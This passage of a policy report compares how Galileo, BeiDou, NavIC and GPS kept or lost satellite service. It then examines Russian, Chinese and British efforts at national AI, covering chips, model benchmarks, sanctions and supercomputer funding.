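The Commission and ESA set up a temporary body, the Galileo Joint Undertaking, to find the investors. In 2005 the two groups of companies still bidding proposed to merge. The Joint Undertaking agreed, which left it with one bid and nothing to compare it with, because the Commission had never worked out what Galileo would cost if the EU bought it outright. Several governments then blocked the talks for the second half of the year in a dispute over which countries would get the control centres and headquarters. The auditors put the cost of the delay and the eventual compromise at €103 million. Officials twice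 postponed the deadline for awarding the contract by a year, while continuing to report good progress, and gave up early in 2007.

That year EU governments decided to pay the full cost, which had by then risen to an estimated €5.6 billion. The public share in the original plan was €1.8 billion, so the bill for taxpayers tripled.

Much of the overrun came from the development phase, whose cost nearly doubled to €2.1 billion. The original budget had no contingency reserve, although space projects typically need a reserve of 10 to 40 per cent. It also left out security requirements that later added an estimated €120 million. Europe's leading space companies had formed a joint venture to build the system, so ESA had little choice of supplier. The venture chose subcontractors partly to spread the work among countries. Galileo should have started commercial service in 2008, but at the end of that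 year it consisted of two test satellites.

Europe could evidently afford Galileo, since it found the money within months of giving up on private investors. The auditors blamed management, because the Commission, ESA, the Joint Undertaking and the member states all had a say but none took full responsibility. The auditors also advised the Commission to make sure it could commit to running and replacing the satellites long term, which might cost up to €10 billion in total over 20 years. Russia had made no such commitment when it completed GLONASS in 1995.

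Galileo opened its service in 2016, eight years late, and has since served more than five billion smartphone users, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026). The European GNSS Service Centre reports that the error in Galileo's distance signal for receivers using two frequencies was between 14 and 49 centimetres in the third quarter of 2025, depending on the satellite and the month. The average for GLONASS in September 2010 was about 1.8 metres, though it has presumably improved since.

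Galileo's cost is hard to establish. Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder* gives about €18 billion by 2021, but that includes Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. Europe also relied partly on other countries to build the system, launching some of the satellites on Russian Soyuz and American Falcon 9 rockets.

Replacing Galileo's satellites now looks better organised than building the constellation was. ESA has launched 34 of the 38 first-generation satellites and ordered 16 of a second generation (ESA, 2026). It ordered the first 12 of these in 2021, plans the first launch for 2028 and expects the last four satellites in 2031. If it launches all 20 remaining satellites by the end of 2032, Galileo will gain a little over three a year, enough to maintain a constellation of 30 if each lasts ten years. The schedule could slip, as most of Galileo's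 earlier ones did.

### BeiDou, one region at a time

China took 26 years to build a global system, but it had a usable one after six. BeiDou went into operation in 2000 with two satellites, according to CGWIC's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*, the text of an earlier government white paper.

Two satellites were enough because the system, unlike GPS, timed signals with a single clock on the ground and took the user's height from a map. The satellites orbited high above the equator in step with the Earth's rotation, so they stayed over the same region. A user's device answered a signal sent through them, and a control centre timed the round trip, so an error in the user's clock did not matter. The centre combined the two distances with the height map to calculate the user's three coordinates, then sent them back. However, users had to transmit, which can give away their location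 and limits how many people the system can serve at once.

China launched three BeiDou satellites between 2000 and 2003 and replaced them in 2010, according to *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*. It formally began building a second stage in 2004, with receivers that, unlike those of the first stage, don't need to transmit, just as GPS receivers don't. That stage has served the Asia-Pacific region since 2012. The third stage covers the world with 30 satellites, 24 of them in medium orbits like those of GPS and GLONASS and six in higher orbits that add coverage over Asia.

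China could build BeiDou slowly because it built the system in stages. GLONASS was a global system from the start, so with half its satellites it gave patchy service everywhere, including Russia. BeiDou's small early constellations gave limited service all day to the region China cared about most. China launched only three satellites in four years, which was enough for BeiDou at that stage but would have been disastrous for GLONASS.

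China put all 30 satellites of BeiDou's third stage into orbit on 18 rockets between November 2017 and June 2020, according to *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System in the New Era* (2022), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. That is more than 11 satellites a year, compared with nine a year for Russia at its fastest, in 1994 and 1995.

China missed one interim target. In May 2016 the director of its satellite navigation office said that the first 18 satellites would be in orbit before 2018 (Xinhua, 2016), but only two were. China had 19 in orbit by December 2018, about a year late. It then made up the time, and the whole system entered service in July 2020, in keeping with a target that China had published before the second stage was complete.

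It is harder to tell how steady the funding was, because China's spending on BeiDou is unclear. Judging by the launches, China seems to have spent modestly in the early 2000s and very heavily from 2017. If so, the budget varied widely, but it grew when the next stage needed it and apparently never ran out.

China was also a partner in Galileo for a time. It signed a cooperation agreement with the EU in 2003, and in October 2004 its National Remote Sensing Centre joined the Joint Undertaking, paying €5 million towards its capital. China also agreed to finance Galileo work by Chinese companies, but not all of that money arrived. The EU closed the Joint Undertaking at the end of 2006. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU had trouble transferring the agreement to the successor body, which damaged relations.

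China had been studying BeiDou's second stage since 1999 and started building it in the same year that it joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, so disappointment with Galileo does not explain why China built BeiDou. But it may have strengthened the case for making BeiDou global. Unlike Russia, which also had hopes for Galileo, China kept building its own system throughout.

The State Council Information Office claims that China developed all of BeiDou's core components itself. The Chinese government has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is even roughly true, BeiDou is much less exposed to sanctions than the GLONASS-K satellites, whose electronics are largely foreign.

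BeiDou has yet to face the problem that ruined GLONASS in the late 1990s, when many satellites needed replacing at about the same time. China launched 30 BeiDou satellites within three years, so they could also wear out within a few years of each other. If they last about ten years, China will have to replace most of the constellation between 2027 and 2030. It has shown that it can launch that fast, but it is not yet clear whether it will do so again.

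### NavIC's clocks

India built NavIC largely for its armed forces, which had reason to distrust GPS after the United States reportedly refused them GPS data in 1999. The system covers India and about 1,500 km around it. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) launched the seven original satellites between July 2013 and April 2016, a much faster start than Europe's or China's. By 2018 India had declared the system operational, according to The Space Review.

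The atomic clocks on the first satellite in India's system stopped working in 2016, three years after its launch, and some of the rubidium clocks on the other six also had faults, according to The Week (2026). ISRO launched a replacement in August 2017, but the rocket's heat shield did not open and the satellite never reached its proper orbit. Another replacement reached orbit in April 2018.

ISRO's *Satellites launched so far* lists no further navigation satellite until May 2023, when NVS-01, the first of a new series, was launched. The next, NVS-02, was launched in January 2025 but failed to reach its final orbit. That left four satellites able to provide positions, the minimum needed. GPS World reported that one of the four was past its planned ten-year life and that another, IRNSS-1F, was partly broken. The clock on IRNSS-1F failed on 13 March 2026, ten years and three days after launch.

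A simple count of satellites would not have revealed the problem, as was the case with GLONASS. In March a minister told parliament that eight of the 11 satellites India had launched were still working. Five of those eight could only relay messages, such as disaster warnings. A satellite without a good clock can still transmit, but a receiver cannot use its signal to measure distance.

Space minister Jitendra Singh confirmed in a written reply, reported by Madhyamam, that NavIC could no longer provide positions by itself with three satellites left. It could still provide the time, because a receiver at a known position only has to solve for its clock error, which takes one satellite. This is useful to telephone networks and banks, but not to a soldier trying to find his position.

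Indian forces could keep using receivers that combine NavIC with foreign signals, according to The Week's *Is NavIC setback a concern for India's national security and defence preparedness?* (2026). But they lost the ability to guide weapons and coordinate units using only Indian satellites, which was the reason India built NavIC.

None of the reports on NavIC's decline attributes it to a shortage of money. The clocks failed for technical reasons, and so did two of the replacement launches, but ISRO was also slow to replace the satellites it lost. If each satellite lasts ten years, keeping seven in service takes 0.7 new ones a year, or about six in the eight and a half years after April 2018. Keeping even four in service would have taken three or four new ones, but India added one over most of that time.

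The five-year gap between launches probably has something to do with the new series. ISRO was developing a satellite with an Indian-made clock alongside the imported ones, and it launched the new series on a larger rocket, the GSLV, which had flown only 20 times by October 2026. Russia had faced the same problem while it waited for the GLONASS-M. ISRO then took until February 2026 to announce what had gone wrong with NVS-02, and ThePrint reports that the failure delayed the next three satellites. Caution was reasonable, since another satellite with the same fault could have been lost too, but any delay was risky because there was no spare in orbit.

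ISRO launched NVS-03 on 30 October 2026 and put it into service on 3 December. Singh said that NavIC had regained "full" service, according to Prokerala's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026). "Full" is generous, because India originally planned seven satellites and only four now provide positioning, one of which has been in orbit since April 2014. If any of the four fails, NavIC will again be unable to give positions by itself. Two more satellites, NVS-04 and NVS-05, were in "advanced stages" in July, according to Business Today (2026).

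### Why GPS did not fall below 24

The United States has also worried about replacing its satellites. In April 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *Global Positioning System*, a report on whether the Air Force could maintain GPS. GPS needed 24 satellites and had 31 in orbit, but many were old. GAO thought they might fail faster than the Air Force could replace them, as AIN's *Federal Watchdog* (2009) reported. The next generation, GPS III, was due in 2014, but GAO expected it to be about two years late, in which case the number of satellites could fall below 24.

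GPS III was in fact more than four years late, with a first launch in December 2018. Yet GPS never fell below 24.

One reason is that the Air Force launched 12 satellites of an intermediate model, the GPS IIF, between May 2010 and February 2016 instead of waiting for GPS III. With 31 satellites at the start and 12 more on the way, GPS could lose 19 and still have 24. The old satellites also lasted longer than GAO had forecast in 2009, some more than twice their design life, though the forecast was reasonable given what GAO knew then. The clocks on India's satellites failed earlier than expected, so no programme should count on long lives in advance.

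Money helped too. The US government planned to spend more than $5.8 billion on GPS satellites and ground control from 2009 to 2013, according to Inside GNSS's *GAO Says GPS III Launch Delay Could Drop Constellation below 24 Satellites*. That is nearly $1.2 billion a year, roughly three times Russia's average annual spending while it was restoring GLONASS.

The warning may have had some effect, since GAO reported to Congress while GPS still had seven more satellites than it needed, and returned to the subject the next year in *Global Positioning System* (2010). But the warning cannot have made much difference, because the Air Force had already ordered the GPS IIF satellites.

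### Money, technology and management

Lack of money was the main cause of trouble only in Russia. Galileo's problem was management, particularly the belief that private companies would pay for something GPS provided for free. NavIC lost service because its technology was faulty and India was slow to replace it. A state can therefore have serious trouble with a second system even if it isn't poor.

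A lapse is not inevitable, however. Galileo and BeiDou have kept up their service since they opened, though neither has yet had to replace a whole generation of satellites. The Russian and Indian systems, which did lapse, both had unreliable or short-lived satellites. Both countries also stopped launching once they had launched the number they had planned, Russia for three years from December 1995 and India for five from April 2018. The EU, by contrast, ordered its second generation while it was still launching the first.

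Each system's years in the table start from its first launch, including launches of test satellites. Galileo's end in 2016, when its service opened.

| System | Years to full service | Worst shortfall | Main cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | 13 (1982–1996) | 6 of 24 satellites in 2001 | Funding cuts and short-lived satellites | State programme with its own budget; longer-lived satellites |
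| Galileo | 11 (2005–2016) | No operational satellites in 2008, when service should have begun | Unrealistic private financing and weak management | Full EU funding |
| BeiDou | 20 (2000–2020) | 2 of 18 planned third-stage satellites at the start of 2018 | Unclear | 17 more satellites in 2018 |
| NavIC | 5 (2013–2018) | 3 of 7 satellites from March to December 2026 | Clock failures, failed launches and slow replacement | New series with Indian-made clocks; back to 4 satellites so far |

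## Russia and China: national AI under chip restrictions

Russia and China each own a complete satellite navigation system, but neither can freely buy the best AI chips. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia because it invaded Ukraine, and to China to slow its progress in advanced computing. Both governments want AI that does not depend on American suppliers, but China is much closer to having it. Chatham House, a British research institute, names only the United States and China as trying to dominate frontier AI.

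### What Russian models are built from

Russia's leading AI developer is Sber, the country's largest bank. The Finance Ministry owns half of it, according to the Indian think tank Gateway House. On 26 November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4, a language model with 708 billion parameters, and published its weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell it. Sber planned to train it on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly twice as many as its predecessor, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026).

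Sber says it trains its models from scratch, without starting from anyone else's parameters. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by its developers, makes this claim for the early models, and salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* repeats it for the third generation. The claim is believable, partly because outsiders can check it. Sber has published GigaChat 4's weights at intermediate stages of training, which would be odd if it had started from a Chinese model.

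GigaChat 4 is similar in design to DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Both are "mixture of experts" models, which means that each of their specialised layers contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. For each token, both models use eight experts out of 256, plus one that is always on. GigaChat 4 therefore uses about 41 billion of its 708 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion.

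According to Antipov, GigaChat 4 also uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention to handle long texts. In a press release reproduced in Псковское агентство информации's *Сбер представил GigaChat 4*, Sber instead credits its "own architecture", which uses a different technique, linear attention. Both accounts could be partly right, since the previous model combined linear attention with an older DeepSeek method.

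Sber did nothing improper, because DeepSeek publishes its methods for others to use. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, Sber would keep its models and could still train new ones, but it would have to find the next improvements itself.

Other Russian companies have started from Chinese weights. *T-pro 2.0* (2026) describes an open-weight model that T-Tech, part of the group that owns the digital bank T-Bank, adapted from Qwen 3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, disclosed in early 2025 that it had used Qwen 2.5 as the starting point for YandexGPT 5 Pro. It is unclear what Yandex's later models are built on. *GigaChat Family*, a competitor's paper, criticises how little information was released about the training and design of YandexGPT and Cotype, a model from the telecoms company MTS.

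### Six months behind China, or one

Sber compared GigaChat 4 with other open-weight models. The table's first two rows come from Sber's press release and the other two from Antipov. GLM is a series of models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in Russian (points) | 86 | Qwen 3.5: 82; GLM-5.3: 73 |
| General tasks (points) | 87 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 87; Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5.3: 82 |
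| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks at a computer's command line | 71.3% | Mistral Large 4: 77.8%; GLM-5.3: 71.7%; DeepSeek 4.1: 61.8% |
| HLE, hard academic questions | 23.9% | DeepSeek 4.1: 43.4% |

GigaChat 4 is a strong model for Russian speakers and a decent one for programmers. It scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. It is far weaker at tasks that require research-level academic knowledge or reasoning.

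The comparison leaves out the frontier models, which are closed American models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic reported the same 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for its Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a year before GigaChat 4. The two companies may have run the test differently, and leading models were already clustered near that score, so the matching results are only a rough guide to the gap, which is probably larger on harder tests.

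Sber ran all these comparisons using its own method, and scores can change a lot with the method. Its page for the previous model, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, lists 42.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 13.5 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Antipov, citing the GigaChat 4 report, gives 64.7 and 30.3 per cent for the same model. The lower scores are for a version that answers without reasoning first, so the higher ones may come from a version that reasons. Clark (2025), writing that June in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 417*, called the scores of Sber's closed models "wildly high" compared with those of its open ones, which did much worse than Qwen 2.5 and the American Llama 3.1. Sber has since published the weights of its flagship models, so others can repeat the tests.

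Sber's managers give different estimates of how far they trail Chinese developers. In September 2026 its chief executive, German Gref, said that by all estimates Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would continue, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, agreed with Gref's gloomy view of the conditions for Russian AI, BFM.ru reported. A month later Dmitry Solntsev, who runs Sber's Siberian branch, said GigaChat was about a month behind the latest DeepSeek, down from a year at the start, according to Век's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026).

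Gref's figure is easier to believe, since he had no reason to make his own company look worse. Sber's test results also support it. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*), averaged 60.1 across Sber's 15 tests, just below the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, which was seven months old. GigaChat 4 may have narrowed the gap since, but a model one month behind DeepSeek would do better than barely half of DeepSeek's score on HLE.

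### Where Russia gets its chips

Yandex and Sber built Russia's best-known AI supercomputers before the 2022 sanctions, using Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips. The most powerful, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has since dropped out of the world's top hundred, according to ifeng's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russian AI.

Sber has almost certainly used newer chips as well. It trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra entirely in 8-bit numbers, which save memory and time but which the V100 and A100 do not support in hardware. Nvidia introduced this format for AI training with the H100, which went on sale in late 2022, months after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia. Sber's example set-up for running GigaChat 4 is two servers with eight H100s each. Sber could have rented H100s abroad or used Chinese chips for training, but the simplest explanation is that it bought H100s through middlemen.

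This trade is large. Kontur's *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian think tank's report of October 2026, estimates that about $4 billion worth of export-controlled chips of all kinds have reached Russia since 2022, at double the pre-war price. In 2024, suppliers shipped more than $416 million worth of computers and servers through India alone. Russia's official imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84 per cent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling*. That figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the true fall was smaller.

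A rough calculation shows why Russia can still train a large model. The work of training is proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3 (37 billion parameters in use, 14.8 trillion tokens) took 2,048 Nvidia chips a little under two months. For GigaChat 4 the product is

(41 × 20) ÷ (37 × 14.8) ≈ 1.5

times as large, so a similar set of chips would need about twelve weeks. At $60,000 each, or double a typical H100 price, 2,048 chips would cost some $120 million before servers and power. Sber made a profit of more than $15 billion in 2024 and could easily afford that.

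However, a final training run is only a small part of developing a model. Gref blamed Russia's lag on a shortage of computing capacity, because the winners are now those who can run many experiments at once. Smugglers can supply a few thousand chips, but American and Chinese companies have hundreds of thousands, too many for anyone to import secretly. So Russia can probably keep following at a distance as long as others publish their methods, but it has little chance of catching up.

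In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to power GigaChat. This would replace one foreign supplier with another, the kind of shift described in The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. According to Kontur, around 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics imports, regardless of manufacturer, already passed through China in 2023.

### Russian chips and Russian data centres

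Kommersant reported that on 30 November 2026 Sber presented its own AI processor, a prototype that works partly with light and performs just over 1 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The two figures may refer to different kinds of operation, and a prototype is meant to prove an idea rather than compete. Still, this chip won't replace Nvidia's in Russian data centres any time soon.

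Sber is also buying into chipmaking. In September 2026, after a deal for the chipmaker Element, it was preparing to take over NM-Tech, which is involved in a project to make 28-nanometre chips, according to Dexter. Smaller numbers denote newer generations of manufacturing. Taiwan's factories began making 28-nanometre chips in 2011 and are now several generations ahead. The most advanced chips require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which Russia cannot buy. A 28-nanometre factory would be useful for cars, weapons and perhaps satellites, but hardly for frontier AI.

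Some companies base claims of independence on how they assemble foreign chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian company that uses grey-market processors and promotes its server design as a "sovereign architecture" because it fits more processors on one board than Western designs do.

Owning data centres has not made Russian AI safe either. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that hold about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The companies restored most services, but full repairs could take up to six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data. The industry was already short of electricity and chips, and the companies would have to replace any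 processors lost in the strikes through the same expensive middlemen.

### A legal definition of sovereignty

The Russian government adopted its first national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin called for a national task force on domestic generative AI, and on 26 July 2026 he signed Russia's first federal AI law. The law took effect on 1 September and covers models with at least a billion parameters. Stricter rules on which models qualify for official status take effect in March 2027.

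The law creates two protected categories, according to the Atlantic Council. A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible. A "national" model may contain foreign components with open licences, as T-pro 2.0 does. Both must run and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a government check that they respect Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

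Neither category apparently requires Russian chips, so GigaChat could officially count as sovereign while running on smuggled Nvidia processors. Russia has previously defined domestic technology mainly by ownership. The Russia Program reports that under a 2015 law, software counted as Russian if foreigners held no more than half of the company that owned it and licence payments abroad stayed below 30 per cent of revenue. Such rules help decide who gets state contracts, but they don't measure what Russia could keep running without foreign suppliers.

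On the day Sber released GigaChat 4, Putin said that Russia had bet on sovereign foundational AI technology and would keep improving it, according to Vedomosti. He also told the government and business to propose ways to develop sovereign AI, RIA Novosti reported. Calling the technology sovereign is fair for GigaChat's weights, doubtful for its design and wrong for the chips.

Sber hopes to sell this kind of sovereignty abroad. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in June 2026 that its intended buyers were governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that could not afford to develop the AI they wanted. He admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones.

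### China's models and its chips

China has several leading AI developers, while Russia has one or two. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI publish the weights of many of their models, and according to CSET, nine of the ten top-ranked open models for quality come from Chinese companies. Sber compared GigaChat 4 with five other models to show that it was world-class, and four of them were Chinese.

Chinese models still trail the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. Adding Gref's six months would put Russia about a year behind the American leaders, which fits the SWE-bench comparison. The sum is rough, since the two estimates use different measures, and Epoch AI's average does not show whether the gap between China and the United States has narrowed or widened during 2026.

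The gap is small given that China has only a fifth as much AI compute as the United States. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules. Washington banned the H800 too in October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers compensated partly by getting more out of each chip, with methods such as 8-bit training and mixture of experts, both of which Sber has adopted.

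China also makes its own AI chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. The share of Chinese AI training now done on them is unclear. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, so large-scale training on them is possible. But that August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia chips for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. Running a finished model is easier for the chips than training one because it requires less communication between processors.

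TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found in 2025 that samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had probably stockpiled these parts before the rules tightened. The GLONASS-K satellites also relied on foreign electronics, but China, unlike Russia, has factories that can make weaker substitutes in large numbers, even though it too has no access to ASML's best machines.

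In China, private companies pay for most of the models and data centres, while the state concentrates on chips, where returns are slower and less certain. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded and financed DeepSeek, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The state set up the third phase of its semiconductor fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), and a separate AI fund followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan.

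These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they do not give an exact split, but they show that China's AI effort has more than one source of money. Alibaba would still have a commercial reason to train models if the state cut its spending, and the chip factories would still have their fund if Alibaba's profits fell.

### Money, parts and users

GLONASS declined in the late 1990s because it lacked steady funding, long-lasting satellites and users who depended on it. Neither Russia's nor China's AI programme is in the same position, but Russia's is closer.

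How much Russia spends on AI is unclear. Much of the money apparently comes from the profits of Sber, which needs AI for its own banking and does not have to ask parliament for funds each year. This makes the funding steadier than the federal budget of the 1990s, but it also leaves the country's main models dependent on one company's fortunes. State backing alone does not guarantee success. Kiselev (2026) points out in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that the social network VK, which subsidiaries of the state gas company Gazprom control, has lost more than 80 per cent of its share value in five years. In 2023 Russia spent about 0.94 per cent of its GDP on research and development, while China spent 2.6 per cent of a far larger GDP. Kiselev adds that Russia's share has barely changed since 2010.

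Russia's weakest point is its supply of parts. In the 1990s it could build its own satellites, however short-lived, but lacked the money to launch them. It now has some money for AI chips but no factory that could make them. China is exposed too, but its problem is the quality and number of its chips, and spending can gradually improve both.

Russia is also losing skilled people. According to ifeng, top specialists in Moscow can earn several times as much in Silicon Valley, plus company shares. Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, now runs Nebius, a Dutch company that signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could win such a deal, partly because of sanctions and partly because customers would not trust the Russian state with their data. He blames Russia's broader technological stagnation on weak property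 rights. China is a difficult case for that theory because it also lacks independent courts, yet leads in open models.

The biggest difference between Russian AI and the GLONASS of the 1990s is the number of users, since GLONASS had hardly any. Yandex's browser, which includes its assistant Alice AI, has 71 million monthly users, according to a 2026 ranking by the American investment firm a16z, cited by ifeng. If Yandex let the assistant decay, millions of people would notice within days. Kiselev calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market and especially the state. That is true by world standards, but a domestic market of that size is enough to keep a service going.

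Part of this demand exists because Western companies have left Russia or restricted access. GLONASS never had such protection, since anyone in Russia could receive GPS for free. Russian AI is only partly protected. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in December 2025 Igor Ashmanov, a Russian software entrepreneur, warned Putin's human rights council that officials were using Western language models for their daily work because the models were better, and would end up leaking state secrets. China has kept ChatGPT out altogether, and its developers compete fiercely for a home market of more than a billion people. They also sell abroad. Zhipu AI sells foreign governments Chinese models together with the hardware to run them locally, in the sovereign AI market that Sber hopes to enter.

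## Britain, South Korea and the European Union: public money for national AI

Britain, South Korea and the EU can buy Nvidia's chips openly, so export controls do not hold back their AI programmes. The main risk is that public funding will stop, which is similar to what made GLONASS lapse. Britain stopped its funding for ten months, and South Korea cut its overall research budget for a year.

### Britain's cancelled supercomputer

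In spring 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised about £900 million for two supercomputers, according to National Technology News' *Edinburgh University to host UK's first 'next gen' supercomputer*. One was Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. The other was to be an "exascale" machine, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. That October the government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the exascale machine, according to *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. Installation was due to begin in 2025.

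The government also set up the AI Research Resource, a network of computers for researchers and start-ups. IT Pro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government* dates this to November 2023. The government promised the network £300 million and then another £500 million.

Labour won the July 2024 election, and by 2 August it had shelved £1.3 billion of these promises: £800 million for Edinburgh and the extra £500 million for the AI Research Resource. The technology ministry said the previous government had never allocated the money in its spending plans, according to Alliance News' *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (2024). The first £300 million survived because the ministry had already distributed it, as The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding* reported. Most of it paid for Isambard-AI.

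Politicians continued to argue about whether there had been a funded project to cancel. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place" (Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024)). His Conservative opponent, Alan Mak, insisted that it had been fully funded (Villegas (2025), *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary*). Both may have been partly right, because a chancellor had announced the money in a budget, but the spending plans then in force ended in March 2025, before most of the costs would have come due. Relying on the announcement, the university had spent £31 million on a new wing for the machine, as Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding* reported.

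The same Labour government recommitted to the Edinburgh supercomputer in June 2025, ten months after cancelling it (Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge*). It promised up to £750 million for Edinburgh and £1 billion to expand the country's AI compute twentyfold by 2030, according to the UK Government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. Together, the two promises are worth up to £450 million more than the funding it had shelved.

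### What the gap cost

The ten-month cancellation has contributed to a delay of two to three years, though the original project might also have run late, as large computer projects often do. EPCC expects to learn in early 2027 who will supply the machine and to start the service in the first quarter of 2028, according to its autumn newsletter (EPCC, 2026). Builders started work in June 2026 and should finish in autumn 2027 (EPCC, *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh*, 2026).

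In slides from May 2025, Parsons (2025), who directs EPCC, noted that the government had extended the life of ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer, to November 2026, but he had no news of a successor. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the state research funder, has kept to that closing date, so Britain will be without its main scientific supercomputer for over a year. Parsons calls the decision inexplicable. This resembles the GLONASS lapse on a small scale, in that the government saved money straight away and users lost their service two years later.

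The cost of this gap is hard to estimate. According to an independent report cited by EPCC, ARCHER2 has produced more than £4.2 billion in economic benefits, or £8 for every £1 invested. If those benefits are spread over about five years of service, a 14-month gap would cost around £1 billion. The true cost is probably far lower, because researchers will move some work to other machines and postpone the rest, and studies of this kind tend to overestimate benefits. The delay also had one benefit, because the new computer will rely on graphics processors and, as Parsons points out, programmers have used the extra years to adapt many common scientific programs to them.

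Much of this loss falls outside AI. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told parliament in July 2025 that exascale computing is "not necessarily for AI" (Parallel Parliament's *University of Edinburgh* (2025)). The AI part of the cancellation was the £500 million for the AI Research Resource, and there the damage shows up as a queue. By June 2026 start-ups had sent in over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours of processor time, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI has about 5,400 processors, so it can supply

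5,400 × 8,760 ≈ 47 million hours a year

if it never stops. The start-ups were asking for the whole machine for 17 months, and academics need it as well. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million, so the cancelled £500 million could have bought two more like it.

### Two sums of £750 million

In June 2026 the British government added a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. Hazell (2026), who works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, breaks down the plan in *UK Sovereign AI*. The largest item is £750 million for a new AI supercomputer with a mixture of chips, due in 2030. Of that, £400 million is for specialised chips, including £150 million committed to buying new designs for running AI models, which would give British chip start-ups a first customer.

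Edinburgh's £750 million is separate from the hardware plan's funding, although Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, places the plan's machine in Edinburgh. Funding for the new machine may overlap with the £1 billion promised in 2025, which was also for expanding the AI Research Resource by 2030, so adding up the announcements could count some money twice.

| Promise | Sum | Position in early December 2026 |
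|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource, 2023 | £300m | Spent or distributed; Isambard-AI is running |
| Edinburgh exascale machine, 2023 | £800m | Cancelled in August 2024 |
| AI Research Resource extension, 2023 | £500m | Cancelled in August 2024 |
| AI compute expansion, 2025 | £1bn | Due by 2030; amount spent unclear |
| Edinburgh supercomputer, 2025 | Up to £750m | Building under construction; no supplier yet |
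| Sovereign AI, launched April 2026 | £500m | First investments made |
| AI Hardware Plan, 2026 | £1.1bn | Main machine due in 2030 |

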